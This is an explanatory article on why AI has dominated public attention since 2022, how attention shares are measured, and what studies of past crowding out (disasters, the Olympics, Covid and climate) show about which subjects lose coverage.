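# Why AI crowds out other subjects in public attention, and how long such dominance has lasted for past technologies

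## What it means for one subject to crowd out others

Public attention is the time and thought that people give to subjects in the news, in online forums and in conversation. Occasionally one subject takes an unusually large share of it and leaves less for the others, an effect usually called crowding out. Artificial intelligence has done this since late 2022. The internet did it in the 1990s, and mobile apps and blockchain (the shared-ledger technology behind Bitcoin) each did it later.

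When one subject crowds out another, the second can drop out of the news even though people still care about it. *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) documents this during the COVID-19 pandemic, comparing surveys of attention and worry in the United States, Italy and China with Twitter and news coverage. As attention to the virus rose, attention to climate change fell, but worry about climate change did not.

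Much of the confusion comes from using the one word "attention" for several different quantities, so some definitions are worth the trouble.

### Shares, arenas and slots

An attention share is the part of all the attention in an arena that goes to one subject. An arena is a place such as a newspaper, a news programme or a forum's front page. If 30 of the 200 articles in a week's newspapers concern AI, AI's share there is 15 per cent. The term "arena" comes from the sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk (1988), who modelled the rise and fall of social problems as a competition among subjects in "public arenas", each with a finite carrying capacity. Carrying capacity is the number of subjects or items that an arena can hold at one time. Column space sets it for a newspaper and airtime for a television channel. Print can cover more topics than broadcast, according to The Journalist's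 Resource, and Maratea argued in *The e-Rise and Fall of Social Problems* that blogs had more room than either.

Saturation is a period in which one subject holds an unusually large attention share in an arena, by that arena's own standards. If ten per cent of a month's articles were about AI, that might be saturation for a general newspaper but a low share for a technology site.

Suppose an arena has 100 slots, of which AI has 10, housing has 18 and other subjects have 72. A year later, AI's share has risen to 40 per cent, and every other subject's share has shrunk proportionally. The number of slots housing now has depends on whether the arena grew.

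| | Before (100 slots) | After, still 100 slots | After, grown to 150 slots |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10 (10%) | 40 (40%) | 60 (40%) |
| Housing | 18 (18%) | 12 (12%) | 18 (12%) |
| Everything else | 72 (72%) | 48 (48%) | 72 (48%) |

Housing's share falls from 18 to 12 per cent in both arenas. In the arena that stayed at 100 slots, housing also loses slots, which is absolute crowding out. In the arena that grew, it keeps all 18 slots and loses only share, which is relative crowding out. (It would still be relative crowding out if housing had gained a few slots while its share fell.) A subject's slots equal its share multiplied by the size of the arena, so a subject whose share drops from *s₁* to *s₂* avoids losing slots only if the arena grows by a factor of at least *s₁/s₂*, which here is 18/12, or 1.5. Had the arena grown only to 130 slots, housing would have ended up with about 16, a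 smaller loss but still an absolute one.

Somebody who reads ten items a day, picked at random, used to see an average of 1.8 about housing and now sees 1.2, whether or not the arena has grown. The 50 new slots don't help housing's readership unless people also read more.

### Why attention is scarce

The economist Herbert Simon gave the classic account in a 1971 essay, which Conversable Economist's *Economics of information overload* (2015) quotes at length. Simon reasoned that a world rich in rabbits is poor in lettuce, because rabbits eat lettuce. Information similarly uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Most of the cost of information therefore falls on the receiver. Simon used to suggest that friends work out what their newspaper cost them with their reading time included. The answer alarmed them, but they kept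 their subscriptions.

The argument still holds. The streaming service Deezer receives 75,000 AI-generated tracks a day, according to *Dream machine* (2026), but listeners have no more waking hours for music than they had in 2016.

Editors face the same shortage before readers do, because a front page has room for only a handful of stories, a bulletin has a fixed running time, and a newsroom has a limited number of reporters. An online feed has unlimited space, but readers' attention is still limited, so the software that ranks the feed does the editor's job of choosing what goes first. *On Online Attention Dynamics* (Castaldo, Frasca and Venturini, 2022) describes a comparison in which the most popular tenth of YouTube videos drew nearly 80 per cent of the views, while a significant number of videos had none.

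Attention can be scarce without its total being fixed, though, since people may read more on a night of big news. *Measuring the impact of hits* (Medo and Rozanova, 2026) tested this by comparing how fast comments on existing items declined when a hit arrived with how fast they declined in quiet periods. On BBC Sport articles and Reddit's world news forum, the two rates differed by about 2 per cent, too little to distinguish from chance. (At the peak of a hit on Reddit, other posts did get about 40 per cent fewer comments a minute, but the dip did not last.) In American cinemas, the cumulative effect of a hit on other films was about 5 per cent over five weeks. This is decent evidence against a strictly fixed pool of attention, but it covers only minutes to weeks, and people cannot keep finding extra time for a story for three years.

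Attention to two subjects can also rise together. *Competing for a Finite Pool of Attention in Social Media* (Kalashi, Badie-Modiri and colleagues, 2026) tracked reposts on the social network Bluesky before and after the Iran–US–Israel conflict began in February 2026. Attention to Israel and Palestine tended to rise along with attention to the new conflict, while other political posts and non-political posts more consistently lost share. Which subjects lose attention therefore depends partly on how closely related they are to the new one.

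### Hype and the hype cycle

Hype is attention and expectations that run ahead of what a technology can yet do. It differs from saturation, though the two are easy to confuse. A technology can fill the news and deserve the coverage, and a small group of investors can hype one that the general press has never mentioned.

The best-known picture of hype is the hype cycle, a curve drawn by Gartner, a firm that sells research and advice on technology to companies. In the explanation attached to Gartner's *Hype Cycle for Software Engineering, 2025* (2025), the vertical axis measures expectations, and the horizontal axis relates them to the technology's proven value over time. The curve climbs steeply, drops, and then rises again more gently to a level stretch. Gartner splits it into five phases:

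1. Innovation trigger. A breakthrough or a product launch gets people talking. Often there is no usable product yet.
2. Peak of inflated expectations. Publicity produces some success stories and a great many failures. Use grows, but there is still more hype than proof.
3. Trough of disillusionment. Trials fail to deliver and interest wanes. Some suppliers fail, and investors keep paying only if the survivors improve their products enough to satisfy early customers.
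4. Slope of enlightenment. Companies work out what the technology is good for, and second- and third-generation products appear. Conservative firms stay cautious.
5. Plateau of productivity. Mainstream adoption takes off and the benefits are plain to see.

Gartner says this process often takes three to five years and that some technologies drop out along the way. Whether real technologies follow the curve is an empirical question. The curve plots expectations rather than attention share, and it follows one technology at a time, so it would look the same whether a technology at its peak had displaced a dozen other subjects or none.

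### How researchers measure attention

Nobody can observe attention directly. Researchers count the traces it leaves, and each kind of trace comes from different people doing different things.

Article counts record what editors chose to publish. They suit long comparisons because newspaper archives go back decades, but they don't measure readership, so an article that nobody opened counts as much as one that a million people finished. One newspaper is also an unreliable proxy for the press as a whole. The results also depend heavily on how the researcher selects the articles. In *Automated Text Classification of News Articles* (2021), Barberá, Boydstun and colleagues found that two reasonable ways of selecting *New York Times* coverage of the economy gave radically different sets of articles.

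Search interest usually means data from Google Trends, a tool that shows how often people search for a term. Google takes a sample of searches, divides the number for the term by all searches in that place and period, and scales the results from 0 to 100, with 100 as the term's peak share. A score of 50 means the term had half its peak share of searches, not necessarily half as many searches.

Environmental researchers have disagreed over whether to measure attention by amount or by share, the same distinction as in the housing example. Several analyses had found search interest in the environment falling. Ficetola (2013), in *Is interest toward the environment really declining*, found declines of similar size for computer science and astrophysics, while leisure terms rose. The most likely explanation was that people had begun using the internet for many other things. McCallum and Bury (2014),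 in *Public interest in the environment is falling*, replied that the proportion of the public interested in a subject drives policy, whatever the number of individuals. Ficetola has the stronger argument on whether people stopped caring, but the share may well be what matters for whether a subject can still get politicians' attention.

Unlike survey answers, search data do not depend on memory or on a wish to impress an interviewer, but they are less reliable than they look. *The (mis)use of Google Trends data in the social sciences* (Hölzl, Keusch and Sajons, 2025) reviewed 360 studies and found that most never checked whether their results held up across samples. The same query on two different days can return series that trend in opposite directions. Terms with a large search volume tend to be stable when viewed over five years or more, while terms with a small volume do not. Google also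 shows very rare searches as zero and adds random noise that is most visible at low volumes. This makes crowding out difficult to study, because the leading subject is easy to measure but the small subjects it may be displacing are the hardest to measure with this tool. Google also changed its data collection in January 2022, so a baseline from before that date was measured slightly differently.

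Pageviews, usually Wikipedia's, count actual visits, so a researcher can see absolute losses as well as relative ones. They reflect curiosity, which follows events. In Pew Research Center's *Wikipedia at 25*, 46 per cent of the articles that topped the monthly rankings since 2015 were about prominent people, often people who had just died. Some views don't reflect curiosity. Pew left the article on Cleopatra out of its rankings because Google's voice assistant had used the name as an example query, which inflated the count. Bots are a bigger problem. According to Computing's *Wikipedia reports traffic drop, blames AI search and social media*, a spike in visits from Brazil in 2025 came from software posing as people, and after the Wikimedia Foundation improved its detection, it found that human views had fallen by about 8 per cent. The foundation attributes the fall partly to AI summaries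 in search results. AI can therefore lower the pageviews of an article on volcanoes, for example, without anybody being less interested in volcanoes, so careful researchers divide an article's views by Wikipedia's total.

Counts of forum posts measure what people write about, which can differ from what they read or discuss. On Reddit's world news forum in early 2018, the median post received a single comment, and Medo and Rozanova found that the top tenth of posts took more than 90 per cent of all comments, so a subject could supply half the posts but hardly any of the discussion. *Paper Espresso* (2026) found a similar gap in AI research: large language models were the most common topic, at 13.6 per cent of papers, yet some niche topics had two to four times the median upvotes. Counting reactions captures some of this difference. Kalashi and colleagues chose reposts because they are deliberate,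 unlike many likes, and far more frequent than original posts. Still, none of these counts include people who read without reacting.

Surveys are the only one of these measures that involves asking people directly, so they are the best evidence on concern. Their accuracy suffers because people misremember or give answers they think are respectable, and because response rates are falling. The wording of the question also affects the results. When pollsters ask for the single most important problem facing the country, one subject's share of the answers can rise only if another's falls.

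Most of these measures begin with a keyword, so they can change when people switch words even if their interest in the subject stays the same. Hölzl and colleagues give the example of the pandemic, which people might have searched for as "coronavirus", "covid" or "pandemic". A researcher who tracked only one of these terms could mistake a change of vocabulary for a change of interest. Google offers broader "topics" that group misspellings, translations and related terms, but in one test a topic scored lower than a single keyword it should have included. According to Princeton SPIA (2018), the university's school of public affairs, the ecologist Zuzana Burivalova wondered whether the public had lost interest in conservation or was merely put off by scientists' words, such as "biodiversity". Her study did not take the relative figures as they stood, and it found that interest was rising, as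 Mongabay's *Google searches reveal public interest in conservation is rising* (2018) reports.

Searching for the keyword "AI" can overstate how much the subject has grown. A firm that sold "predictive analytics" in 2019 can sell the same product as AI today, and the search will count the renamed product as a new subject. Articles on two subjects are also hard to count. If a researcher files a newspaper piece on chatbots in schools under AI, education appears to have lost an article, though teachers and parents are still reading about schools. Sorting by meaning instead of keyword solves only part of this. Kalashi and colleagues had a language model sort posts into five categories and estimated from a hand-checked sample that about 97 per cent of its labels were right, but each post could go into only one category, even if it was about two wars.

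## How much attention AI has taken since 2022

How much attention AI gets depends heavily on how attention is measured. By early 2026, AI came up on about two-thirds of large American companies' calls with investors, and the names of AI tools were among the most common Google searches. But very few of the web pages Americans visited in 2025 were about AI, and it is not among the leading answers when pollsters ask people to name their country's most important problem. These measures can't be averaged into one figure because they have different denominators, and few cover every year since 2022.

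### News articles and web pages

The most useful measure would be AI's share of all news articles each year, but most researchers count only the articles about AI. The closest available figure comes from a finance paper on whether worries about AI affect stock prices. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (Shen, 2026) searched all 387,051 articles that *The Wall Street Journal* published from 2016 to 2025 for those containing at least one of 33 AI terms and at least one of 139 risk-related words, such as "threat", "fear" or "crisis". These made up 0.31 per cent of the newspaper's articles in 2016 and 7.70 per cent in 2025, with the steepest rise after 2022.

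At least 7.70 per cent of *Journal* articles mention AI, since that figure counts only those that also use a risk word. It doesn't show how many articles are about AI. Shen sorted the articles into 18 topics and read the 20 most typical of each, looking for a real discussion of harm from AI. In four topics, no more than three of the 20 had one, and some articles used AI words and risk words about separate matters. The *Journal* is a business newspaper, and a general newspaper may well give AI less space.

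The evidence for the press as a whole is mostly journalists' impressions. According to Straight Arrow's *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what’s happening*, AI coverage grew rapidly in 2023 and outpaced coverage of other big technology stories such as cryptocurrency.

To study what people read rather than what newspapers print, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2025), in *What Web Browsing Data Tells Us About How AI Appears Online*, used the browsing records of 900 American adults for March 2025, covering 2.46 million page visits. They fetched the text of each page, checked it for AI terms, and trained a model to separate passing mentions from pages that were mainly about AI or showed an active interest in it, such as a chatbot's website.

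About 7 per cent of visits were to a page that mentioned AI. Fewer than 0.05 per cent were to a page in the narrower group, or under 1,230 visits in a month among 900 people. Many of the passing mentions were unrelated to what the visitor was reading. For instance, Facebook pages had a link to Meta's AI tool in the sidebar, and Amazon put AI-written summaries above its customer reviews. Fifty-two per cent of the people visited a news page containing an AI term, but only 8 per cent visited a story that discussed AI in any depth.

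The method misses phone apps, pages behind a login and the feeds that social networks assemble for each user, so people surely came across more AI than this. The data are also from March 2025, which is a while ago. Still, the large gap between 7 per cent and 0.05 per cent matters for crowding out, because a stock-market report with one sentence about an AI chipmaker is still about the stock market and hasn't displaced another subject.

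### Google searches

AI rose quite suddenly in Google's annual lists of top trending searches. In 2024, sport led the worldwide list, with football's Copa América first (Fortune, 2024). In 2025, Google's AI model Gemini was first, and the Chinese model DeepSeek also made the top ten, according to Android Central's *Google's 2025 search data reveals a world gripped by Gemini and chaos*.

These lists rank searches by growth, though, not volume. According to Search Engine Land, trending searches are those whose traffic spiked most over a sustained period compared with the year before. A subject searched heavily in both years would not appear, and a new product with a memorable name has an advantage.

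AI also ranks high by search volume. Glimpse (2026), a company that sells data on trends, put ChatGPT and Gemini among the 20 most common Google searches in February 2026 and Claude among the top 50. (Gemini is also a star sign and Claude a first name, so a few of those searches were presumably about something else.) Glimpse notes that many top searches come from people using Google to reach another site, such as YouTube or Gmail, and somebody who types "ChatGPT" probably wants to open it. The rankings are therefore evidence of how widely people use AI, but only weak evidence of how much they think about it as a subject.

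### Wikipedia and the trouble with baskets

*AI Ate the Future*, by the writer Dror Poleg, is one of the few attempts to compare attention to AI with attention to other subjects both before and after 2022. Poleg chose twenty topics related to the future, added up the yearly views of their English Wikipedia articles, and divided the views of the "Artificial intelligence" article by the total. AI's share rose from 28.4 per cent in 2019 to 41.0 per cent in 2025.

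Using the same twenty articles every year has advantages. Poleg could not add a topic after it became popular, and changes in Wikipedia's total traffic largely cancel out if they affect all twenty articles alike.

The basket can't show AI's share of attention in general. Poleg says the list is an editorial choice and that the result is dominance within a watchlist, not within Wikipedia. Both percentages, and so the size of the increase, depend on which articles are listed. If the list had included a twenty-first article that drew exactly as many views as AI's in both years, AI's share would still have risen, but from 22.1 to 29.1 per cent, a gain of 7 points instead of the 12.6 Poleg found.

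Poleg describes the series as measuring how one technology "displaced" other topics. That is true of their shares but may not be true of their views. The other nineteen topics fell from 71.6 to 59.0 per cent of the basket. By the arithmetic of the housing example, if the basket's total views grew by about 21 per cent or more over the six years (71.6/59.0 ≈ 1.21), these topics lost no views overall, and the crowding out was only relative.

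AI's share was already 28.4 per cent in 2019, more than five times an equal share among twenty topics, so its lead predates ChatGPT by years. The series may understate the growth of interest since 2022, because AI's share counts visits to only one Wikipedia article and leaves out people who went to the pages on ChatGPT or OpenAI instead.

### Earnings calls

The most consistent data since 2023 come from earnings calls, the quarterly calls on which executives discuss results with investors. FactSet, a financial-data company, uses transcripts to count how many calls by companies in the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies, include the term "AI". *Highest Number of S&P 500 Companies Citing “AI” on Q2 Earnings Calls* (Butters, 2023) reported 177 calls for the second quarter of 2023, a ten-year record. *Highest Number of S&P 500 Earnings Calls Citing “AI”* (Butters, 2026) reported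 the latest record, 337.

| Results for | Calls mentioning "AI" |
|---|---|
| Q2 2023 | 177 |
| Q3 2023 | 152 |
| Q2 2024 | 210 |
| Q4 2024 | 241 |
| Q1 2025 | 210 |
| Q2 2025 | 287 |
| Q3 2025 | 306 |
| Q4 2025 | 334 |
| Q1 2026 | 337 |

The average over the five years to late 2023 was 67 calls a quarter, according to FactSet. The 337 calls in the first quarter of 2026 were 68 per cent of the 498 that companies held.

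Tariffs briefly came up on more S&P 500 earnings calls than AI in 2025, even though earnings calls are where AI has been most prominent. Butters (2025), in *33% Decline in the Number of S&P 500 Earnings Calls Citing “Tariffs”*, found that tariffs were cited on 238 calls for the third quarter, down by a third from the quarter before. That implies about 355 calls in the second quarter, against 287 for AI. By the first quarter of 2026, FactSet counted 337 calls citing AI and 220 citing inflation.

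One weakness of this measure is that a chief executive who says "AI" once in an hour counts the same as one who talks about nothing else. Mentions of AI can also leave older subjects in place. St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) describes companies increasingly bringing AI into their discussions of productivity, so an analyst could classify the same remark under either subject. Executives are also an unusual sample of the public, since they speak to investors who may be hoping to hear about AI.

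### What AI coverage is about

Much AI news is about a few companies and the people who run them. Carma's *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* is based on a study of 12,000 articles that 500 leading outlets in 37 markets published in 2025. Carma sells media measurement to companies, so it has a commercial interest in getting such studies noticed. The sample also averages only 24 articles per outlet for the year.

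OpenAI received 22 per cent of the coverage of individual companies and Anthropic 4 per cent. ChatGPT appeared in 36 per cent of all the articles, DeepSeek in 19 per cent, Gemini in 11 per cent and Claude in 4 per cent. The AI leaders who received the most attention were Sam Altman of OpenAI (33 per cent), Elon Musk (27 per cent) and Jensen Huang of Nvidia (13 per cent). Chief executives made up 43 per cent of the leading commentators.

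When articles discussed uses of AI, they usually focused on work. Automation and efficiency accounted for 25 per cent of this coverage, and help with decisions for 19 per cent. Creating and editing content came third, at 15 per cent, and provoked more fear and anger than any other use.

Carma rated 57 per cent of AI coverage as positive, and 69 per cent of articles on investment. These percentages measure the tone of AI coverage and don't show how much of the news was about AI.

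AI incidents, events in which an AI system caused harm, have been getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news, according to the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Other AI news has therefore crowded out news about harm in relative terms. The OECD runs a monitor of these incidents and of hazards, events in which an AI system could have caused harm. *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that the monitor draws on a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those on the same event together. The monitor only receives events already tagged as AI, so it can't show how AI compares with other news.

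The kinds of harm reported have also changed. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the reports into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health, and finds that some are gaining share, some fluctuate and others are declining. Before 2023, self-driving vehicles, facial recognition and content-moderation software were among the systems most often involved in reported incidents. According to TIME, incidents involving deepfake video (realistic fake footage made with AI) have since outnumbered those three combined. Reports of people using AI maliciously, mainly for scams and disinformation, have grown eightfold since 2022.

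### AI against wars, elections and the economy

Major events still draw more news searches than AI. The American election was the leading news search worldwide in 2024, according to Fortune. In 2025, when Gemini topped the overall search list, the leading global news event was the assassination of the American activist Charlie Kirk. In *Year in Search 2025*, Google's own summary, Rogers (2025) introduces 2025 as the year of an American pope, the film *KPop Demon Hunters* and new AI breakthroughs. It seems right to list AI as one of several prominent subjects.

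Surveys show a similar pattern. Gallup regularly asks Americans to name, in their own words, the most important problem facing the country, then sorts the answers into categories. Fox 29's *Here's what most Americans say the country's top problem is* reports that the most common answer in February 2026 was some aspect of government, which 29 per cent named.

The Iran war began at the end of that month, after Gallup had finished polling. By the autumn, the economy, healthcare and the war were voters' top three priorities in the congressional elections, according to Saad (2026) in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*. AI was not among them, nearly four years after ChatGPT's release.

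AI is not the most commonly named problem in other countries either. Gallup asked adults in 107 countries a similar question, and a median of 23 per cent named the economy, according to Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (2026). That was more than double the share for work, politics or safety, the next most common answers.

People may worry about AI without naming it to Gallup, because the question favours broad answers. A translator who expects to lose work to a chatbot might well say "jobs" or "the economy", and Gallup couldn't tell that AI was behind the answer. Gallup also asks only about problems, so people who find AI fascinating, useful or mildly irritating have no reason to mention it.

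People show more concern when asked directly. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, found that 27 per cent of American workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year. The question was about technology in general, but AI is the most likely reason for such a fast rise. A growing minority can fear what AI will do to their own work while government and the economy remain the most common answers to the broader question.

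It is less clear whether the press exaggerates these fears. Carma compared the tone of coverage with what audiences reported and concluded that the media overstate the intensity of anxiety about AI in more than half of the countries studied, and overstate how positive people feel in most markets, particularly in the West. Both could easily be true if strong feelings of either kind make better stories than indifference.

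### Signs of a plateau or of fatigue

The number of companies mentioning AI on earnings calls has almost stopped growing. It rose by 28 between the third and fourth quarters of 2025 but by only three in the next quarter. Growth has slowed partly because the number is close to its limit in information technology, where 97 per cent of calls already mention AI.

Even so, the amount of talk may still be growing. In August 2026, Daily Chartbook's *AI-related mentions on S&P 500 earnings calls excluding Information Technology* (2026), an item in a newsletter of financial charts, put mentions outside the technology sector at roughly 2.7 times the previous year's level. The two measures are compatible because roughly the same companies are bringing AI up more often.

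The count fell by 16 per cent in the third quarter of 2023, which could have looked like the end of a fad, and from 241 to 210 in early 2025. Both times it later rose to new highs, so one flat quarter is weak evidence of a lasting change.

Public awareness of AI also has little room left to grow. Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), a survey in several countries, found that the share of people who had heard of at least one of 13 AI tools rose from 78 to 90 per cent in a year. AI's novelty must therefore be wearing off for most people. Far fewer people use such tools every week, though that share rose from 18 to 34 per cent over the same year.

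There is little evidence that people are tired of AI news. The closest evidence in Carma's study is that optimism in the coverage spiked around model launches, major conferences and big investment announcements but did not last in between. That describes journalists' tone, which doesn't show how interested readers are. Google's trending lists don't show this either, because they rank growth in searches. AI tools could drop off next year's list even if people search for them as often as ever.

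## Which subjects lose when one gains

When AI takes a larger share of attention, all other subjects together get a smaller one, but some may lose more than others. Suppose a newspaper raises AI's share of its space from 1 per cent to 10. If the other subjects shrink in proportion, each gives up about an eleventh of its share, which few readers would notice. If the loss falls entirely on a science and technology section that used to fill 15 per cent of the paper, that section loses three-fifths of its space.

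Researchers have mostly studied which subjects lose attention by looking at wars, disasters and a pandemic, because those began on a known date, unlike AI's rise. Their results suggest that some subjects lose more than others, and that the pattern is somewhat consistent.

### The zero-sum account

In Hilgartner and Bosk's public arenas model, which gave the field the term carrying capacity, arenas such as newspapers and parliaments influence one another. A problem that gets into the newspapers is more likely to be debated in parliament, and that debate can bring more newspaper coverage. They thought this feedback increased attention to a problem, while each arena's limited capacity, competition from other problems and the need for sustained drama restrained it.

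The result is a steep hierarchy. According to Geels and Penna (2015), quoted in Hudson's *Celebrity status*, a few problems reach "celebrity status", a larger number get some attention because professionals, activists and interest groups work to keep them alive, and most stay on the margins. If that is right, a problem that newly reaches celebrity status presumably takes attention mainly from the middle group, since problems on the margins have hardly any to lose.

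In *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction*, the communication researcher Zhu (1992) proposed an explicit theory that when one issue gains attention, another loses it. A network newscast of the time had about 22 minutes for 12 to 15 stories, and the front page of *The New York Times* had room for seven or eight. The public's attention was also limited, since even when pollsters let people name as many important issues as they liked, the average person named no more than four or five.

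Zhu's equation describes how the number of people concerned about an issue changes from one week to the next:

ΔP = b · Σ(M × Q) − c · Σ(N × P)

- ΔP is the change in the percentage of people who name the issue as the country's most important problem.
- M is the number of news stories about the issue in the previous week.
- Q is the percentage of people who named a particular rival issue that week.
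- N is the number of stories about that rival.
- P is the percentage who named the issue itself.
- b and c are rates, which the researcher estimates from the data. They measure how readily coverage moves people.
- Σ means adding up the results for all the rivals.

In the first half, recruitment, stories about an issue attract people who had been worried about something else. In the second half, defection, stories about competing issues draw the issue's followers away.

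Suppose the press runs 30 stories a week about the budget deficit and 60 about a war, 20 per cent of people name the deficit and 10 per cent the war, and b and c are both 0.002. The deficit gains 0.002 × 30 × 10 = 0.6 points and loses 0.002 × 60 × 20 = 2.4, a net fall of 1.8 points in a week. The fall gets smaller each week and stops when the deficit has 10 per cent and the war 20, because gains and losses are then both 1.2. With equal rates, concern ends up divided in the same ratio as coverage. An issue with few followers also loses few, however heavily the press covers its rival, which fits the guess about the middle of the hierarchy.

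Zhu tested the equation on the federal deficit, the Persian Gulf conflict and the recession, the three problems Americans named most between June 1990 and April 1991. The data were 16 national polls and weekly counts of stories on the front page of *The New York Times* and the evening news of three networks. The deficit and the war took followers from each other at nearly equal strength (0.53 and 0.47 in the equation's units). The deficit gained around the government shutdown of October 1990. The war gained after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August, and again as the American-led allies built up their forces.

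The recession was an exception, as coverage of the deficit and of the war raised concern about it. Zhu thought this was probably because reporters on both stories kept speculating about the damage to the economy.

Zhu counted four of the six relationships among these issues as competitive. But two of the four, the effects of recession news in drawing away people worried about the other two issues, were not statistically significant, so the firm support comes from one pair of issues over ten months. The three issues made up only 40 per cent of poll answers, and the test assumed that people moved only among them. Poll totals also cannot show that individuals switched from one issue to another. Zhu acknowledged both limits and presented zero-sum competition as a general rule with exceptions.

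McCombs and Zhu (1995) then asked whether the public agenda's capacity had grown, using Americans' answers from 1954 to 1994 to the question about the country's most important problem. Capacity had stayed roughly constant, although Americans had become much better educated. But attention had spread across more kinds of issue, so issues came and went faster.

Three decades after the original theory, its author was less sure of it. In *Competition, Cooperation, and Coexistence*, Peng and Zhu (2022) studied the American public agenda from 1958 to 2020 as an ecosystem and said it was unsettled whether issues mainly compete or cooperate.

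### Olympics, earthquakes and American aid

In May 1999 a storm in India killed a reported 278 people and affected 40,000. On the same day a 15-year-old shot and wounded six classmates near Atlanta, a month after the Columbine massacre. American television networks covered the shooting and ignored the storm. A year earlier, when there was less other news, they had covered an Indian storm of about the same size. The American ambassador declared that earlier storm a disaster two days after it struck, which released relief money, but the United States government gave none to the victims of the 1999 storm.

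Eisensee and Strömberg (2007), in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, tested whether this pair was typical, using 5,212 natural disasters from 1968 to 2002. Worse disasters get both more news and more aid, so they couldn't simply compare covered and uncovered disasters. Instead, they used two things that fill the news but are unrelated to how bad a foreign disaster is. These were the Olympic Games and news pressure, the number of minutes a bulletin gives to its three leading stories. On the day of the O.J. Simpson verdict in October 1995, news pressure averaged sixteen and a half minutes, and NBC covered nothing but the verdict.

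The networks covered about 10 per cent of disasters overall, but the Olympics cut a disaster's chance of coverage by about 5 percentage points. They also cut its chance of American relief, normally about 20 per cent, by about 6 points. When the top three stories ran 2.4 minutes longer, the chance of coverage fell by 4 points and the chance of relief by 3. The Olympics result is about as clean as evidence of crowding out gets, because the timing of the Games doesn't depend on when disasters happen.

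Competition for news coverage seems to have mainly hurt disasters of middling newsworthiness. Some disasters, such as the 2004 Indian Ocean earthquake, were certain to get relief whatever the networks did, and many small ones were never going to get it. For disasters on the borderline of being newsworthy, appearing on television raised the chance of relief by around 70 percentage points, though that estimate is imprecise. Eisensee and Strömberg thought the average effect across all disasters was unlikely to exceed 16 points.

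They also checked for "disaster fatigue", the idea that one catastrophe uses up people's patience for the next, and found the opposite. A disaster was around 7 per cent more likely to make the news if the networks had covered one of the same type on a different continent within the previous three days.

Swedish television news shows the same difference between unrelated and related subjects. In a study of 30 years of coverage, Djerf-Pierre found that economic and war news crowded out environmental stories in times of crisis (cited in Rauchfleisch, Siegen and Vogler, 2021, *How COVID-19 Displaced Climate Change*). But another Djerf-Pierre study, covering every environmental story on the main public-service news programme from 1961 to 2010, found that a surge of interest in one kind of environmental problem brought more attention to the others.

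### Covid and the climate

The pandemic was a much larger shock than any Olympics, at times filling up to 70 per cent of Swiss news coverage. Rauchfleisch and colleagues call it a "killer issue", a term from German research for a sudden, urgent subject that takes attention from "victim issues". They collected just over a million items from 34 Swiss news outlets, along with the tweets of nearly 300,000 Swiss users, from April 2019 to October 2020. They used the data up to January 2020 to forecast how much climate coverage there would have been without the virus.

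Climate coverage was crowded out in absolute terms, with 46 per cent fewer articles than forecast, or about 60 fewer a day. Climate tweets were 55 per cent below forecast.

The 46 per cent is probably on the high side as a measure of displacement. The forecast was based on months that included the school strikes, a Swiss election with climate as a prominent theme, a UN conference and Australian bushfires, and some decline from that peak was likely anyway. The pandemic also left fewer climate events to cover, and strikers moved their protests online, where there was little for television to film.

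Climate campaigners used hashtags such as #fighteverycrisis to try to link their subject to Covid, which was getting more attention. In 2020, 11 per cent of Swiss climate tweets mentioned Covid, but only 0.5 per cent of Covid tweets mentioned climate.

#### Did people stop worrying?

Psychologists have two hypotheses about how a new threat affects people's responses to older ones. The finite pool of attention is the hypothesis that noticing one threat more means noticing others less. The finite pool of worry is the stronger claim that fear of one threat reduces fear of others. The psychologist Elke Weber named the second hypothesis in 2006, according to Climate Institute's *There's been a shift in how we think about climate change*.

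Weber was among the researchers who tested both during the pandemic and found that attention to climate change fell while worry held up. *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2020), an early presentation of that work, used about 20,000 survey responses, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles from six cities. As Covid took up more of the news and of Twitter, climate change and terrorism lost attention, but the economy and unemployment gained it. Worry about climate change and terrorism, however, rose with the number of Covid cases. The economy's gain repeats the pattern in Zhu's recession result, where a subject gains attention if the leading story keeps bringing it up.

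Smirnov and Hsieh, however, found less fear and anger in climate tweets from 2019 to 2021 as Covid cases and deaths rose. The abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The finite pool of worry* (2022), says this supports the finite pool of worry. But tweets show only what people chose to say in public. The angriest climate campaigners may have been tweeting about the virus instead, which would be a shift of attention rather than a drop in worry about the climate.

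Asking the same people twice is a better test. Verachtert, Stiers and Hooghe (2022), in *Did the COVID-19 Pandemic Reduce Attention to Environmental Issues*, surveyed the same 634 Belgian parents in September 2019 and again from June 2020. Their environmental attitudes, scored from 0 to 1, went from 0.737 to 0.731, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Their recycling and waste-cutting improved slightly.

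Attitudes toward environmental policy did worsen among parents who agreed that green measures should wait until the economy was safe. Verachtert and colleagues read this as partial support for zero-sum competition. However, they asked that question only in the second survey, so the parents who agreed may already have been turning against environmental policy.

CU Boulder (2020) describes experiments in which directing people's attention to an environmental risk, even for a moment, made it seem more frightening and more worth dealing with. A subject that people hear little about for years could therefore lose their concern too, though more slowly than it lost their attention.

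#### How fast climate came back

Swiss climate activists won substantial coverage again in September 2020, about seven months after Covid-19 took over the news, when they protested outside parliament in Bern. Kalashi and colleagues report that Repke and colleagues (2024) followed 13.5 million climate tweets over a longer period and found a substantial decline, then a recovery towards pre-pandemic levels. In April 2021 the British broadcaster Sky began a daily climate show.

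Recovery can take longer. Verachtert and colleagues recall that participants in a 1972 UN conference expected the environment to dominate politics. The economic crisis of 1973 pushed it off the agenda, and it didn't return to the top of global politics until the Brundtland report of 1987. In 2020 climate change had a protest movement and scheduled UN summits to bring it back, which may partly explain its faster recovery.

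### A new war on Bluesky

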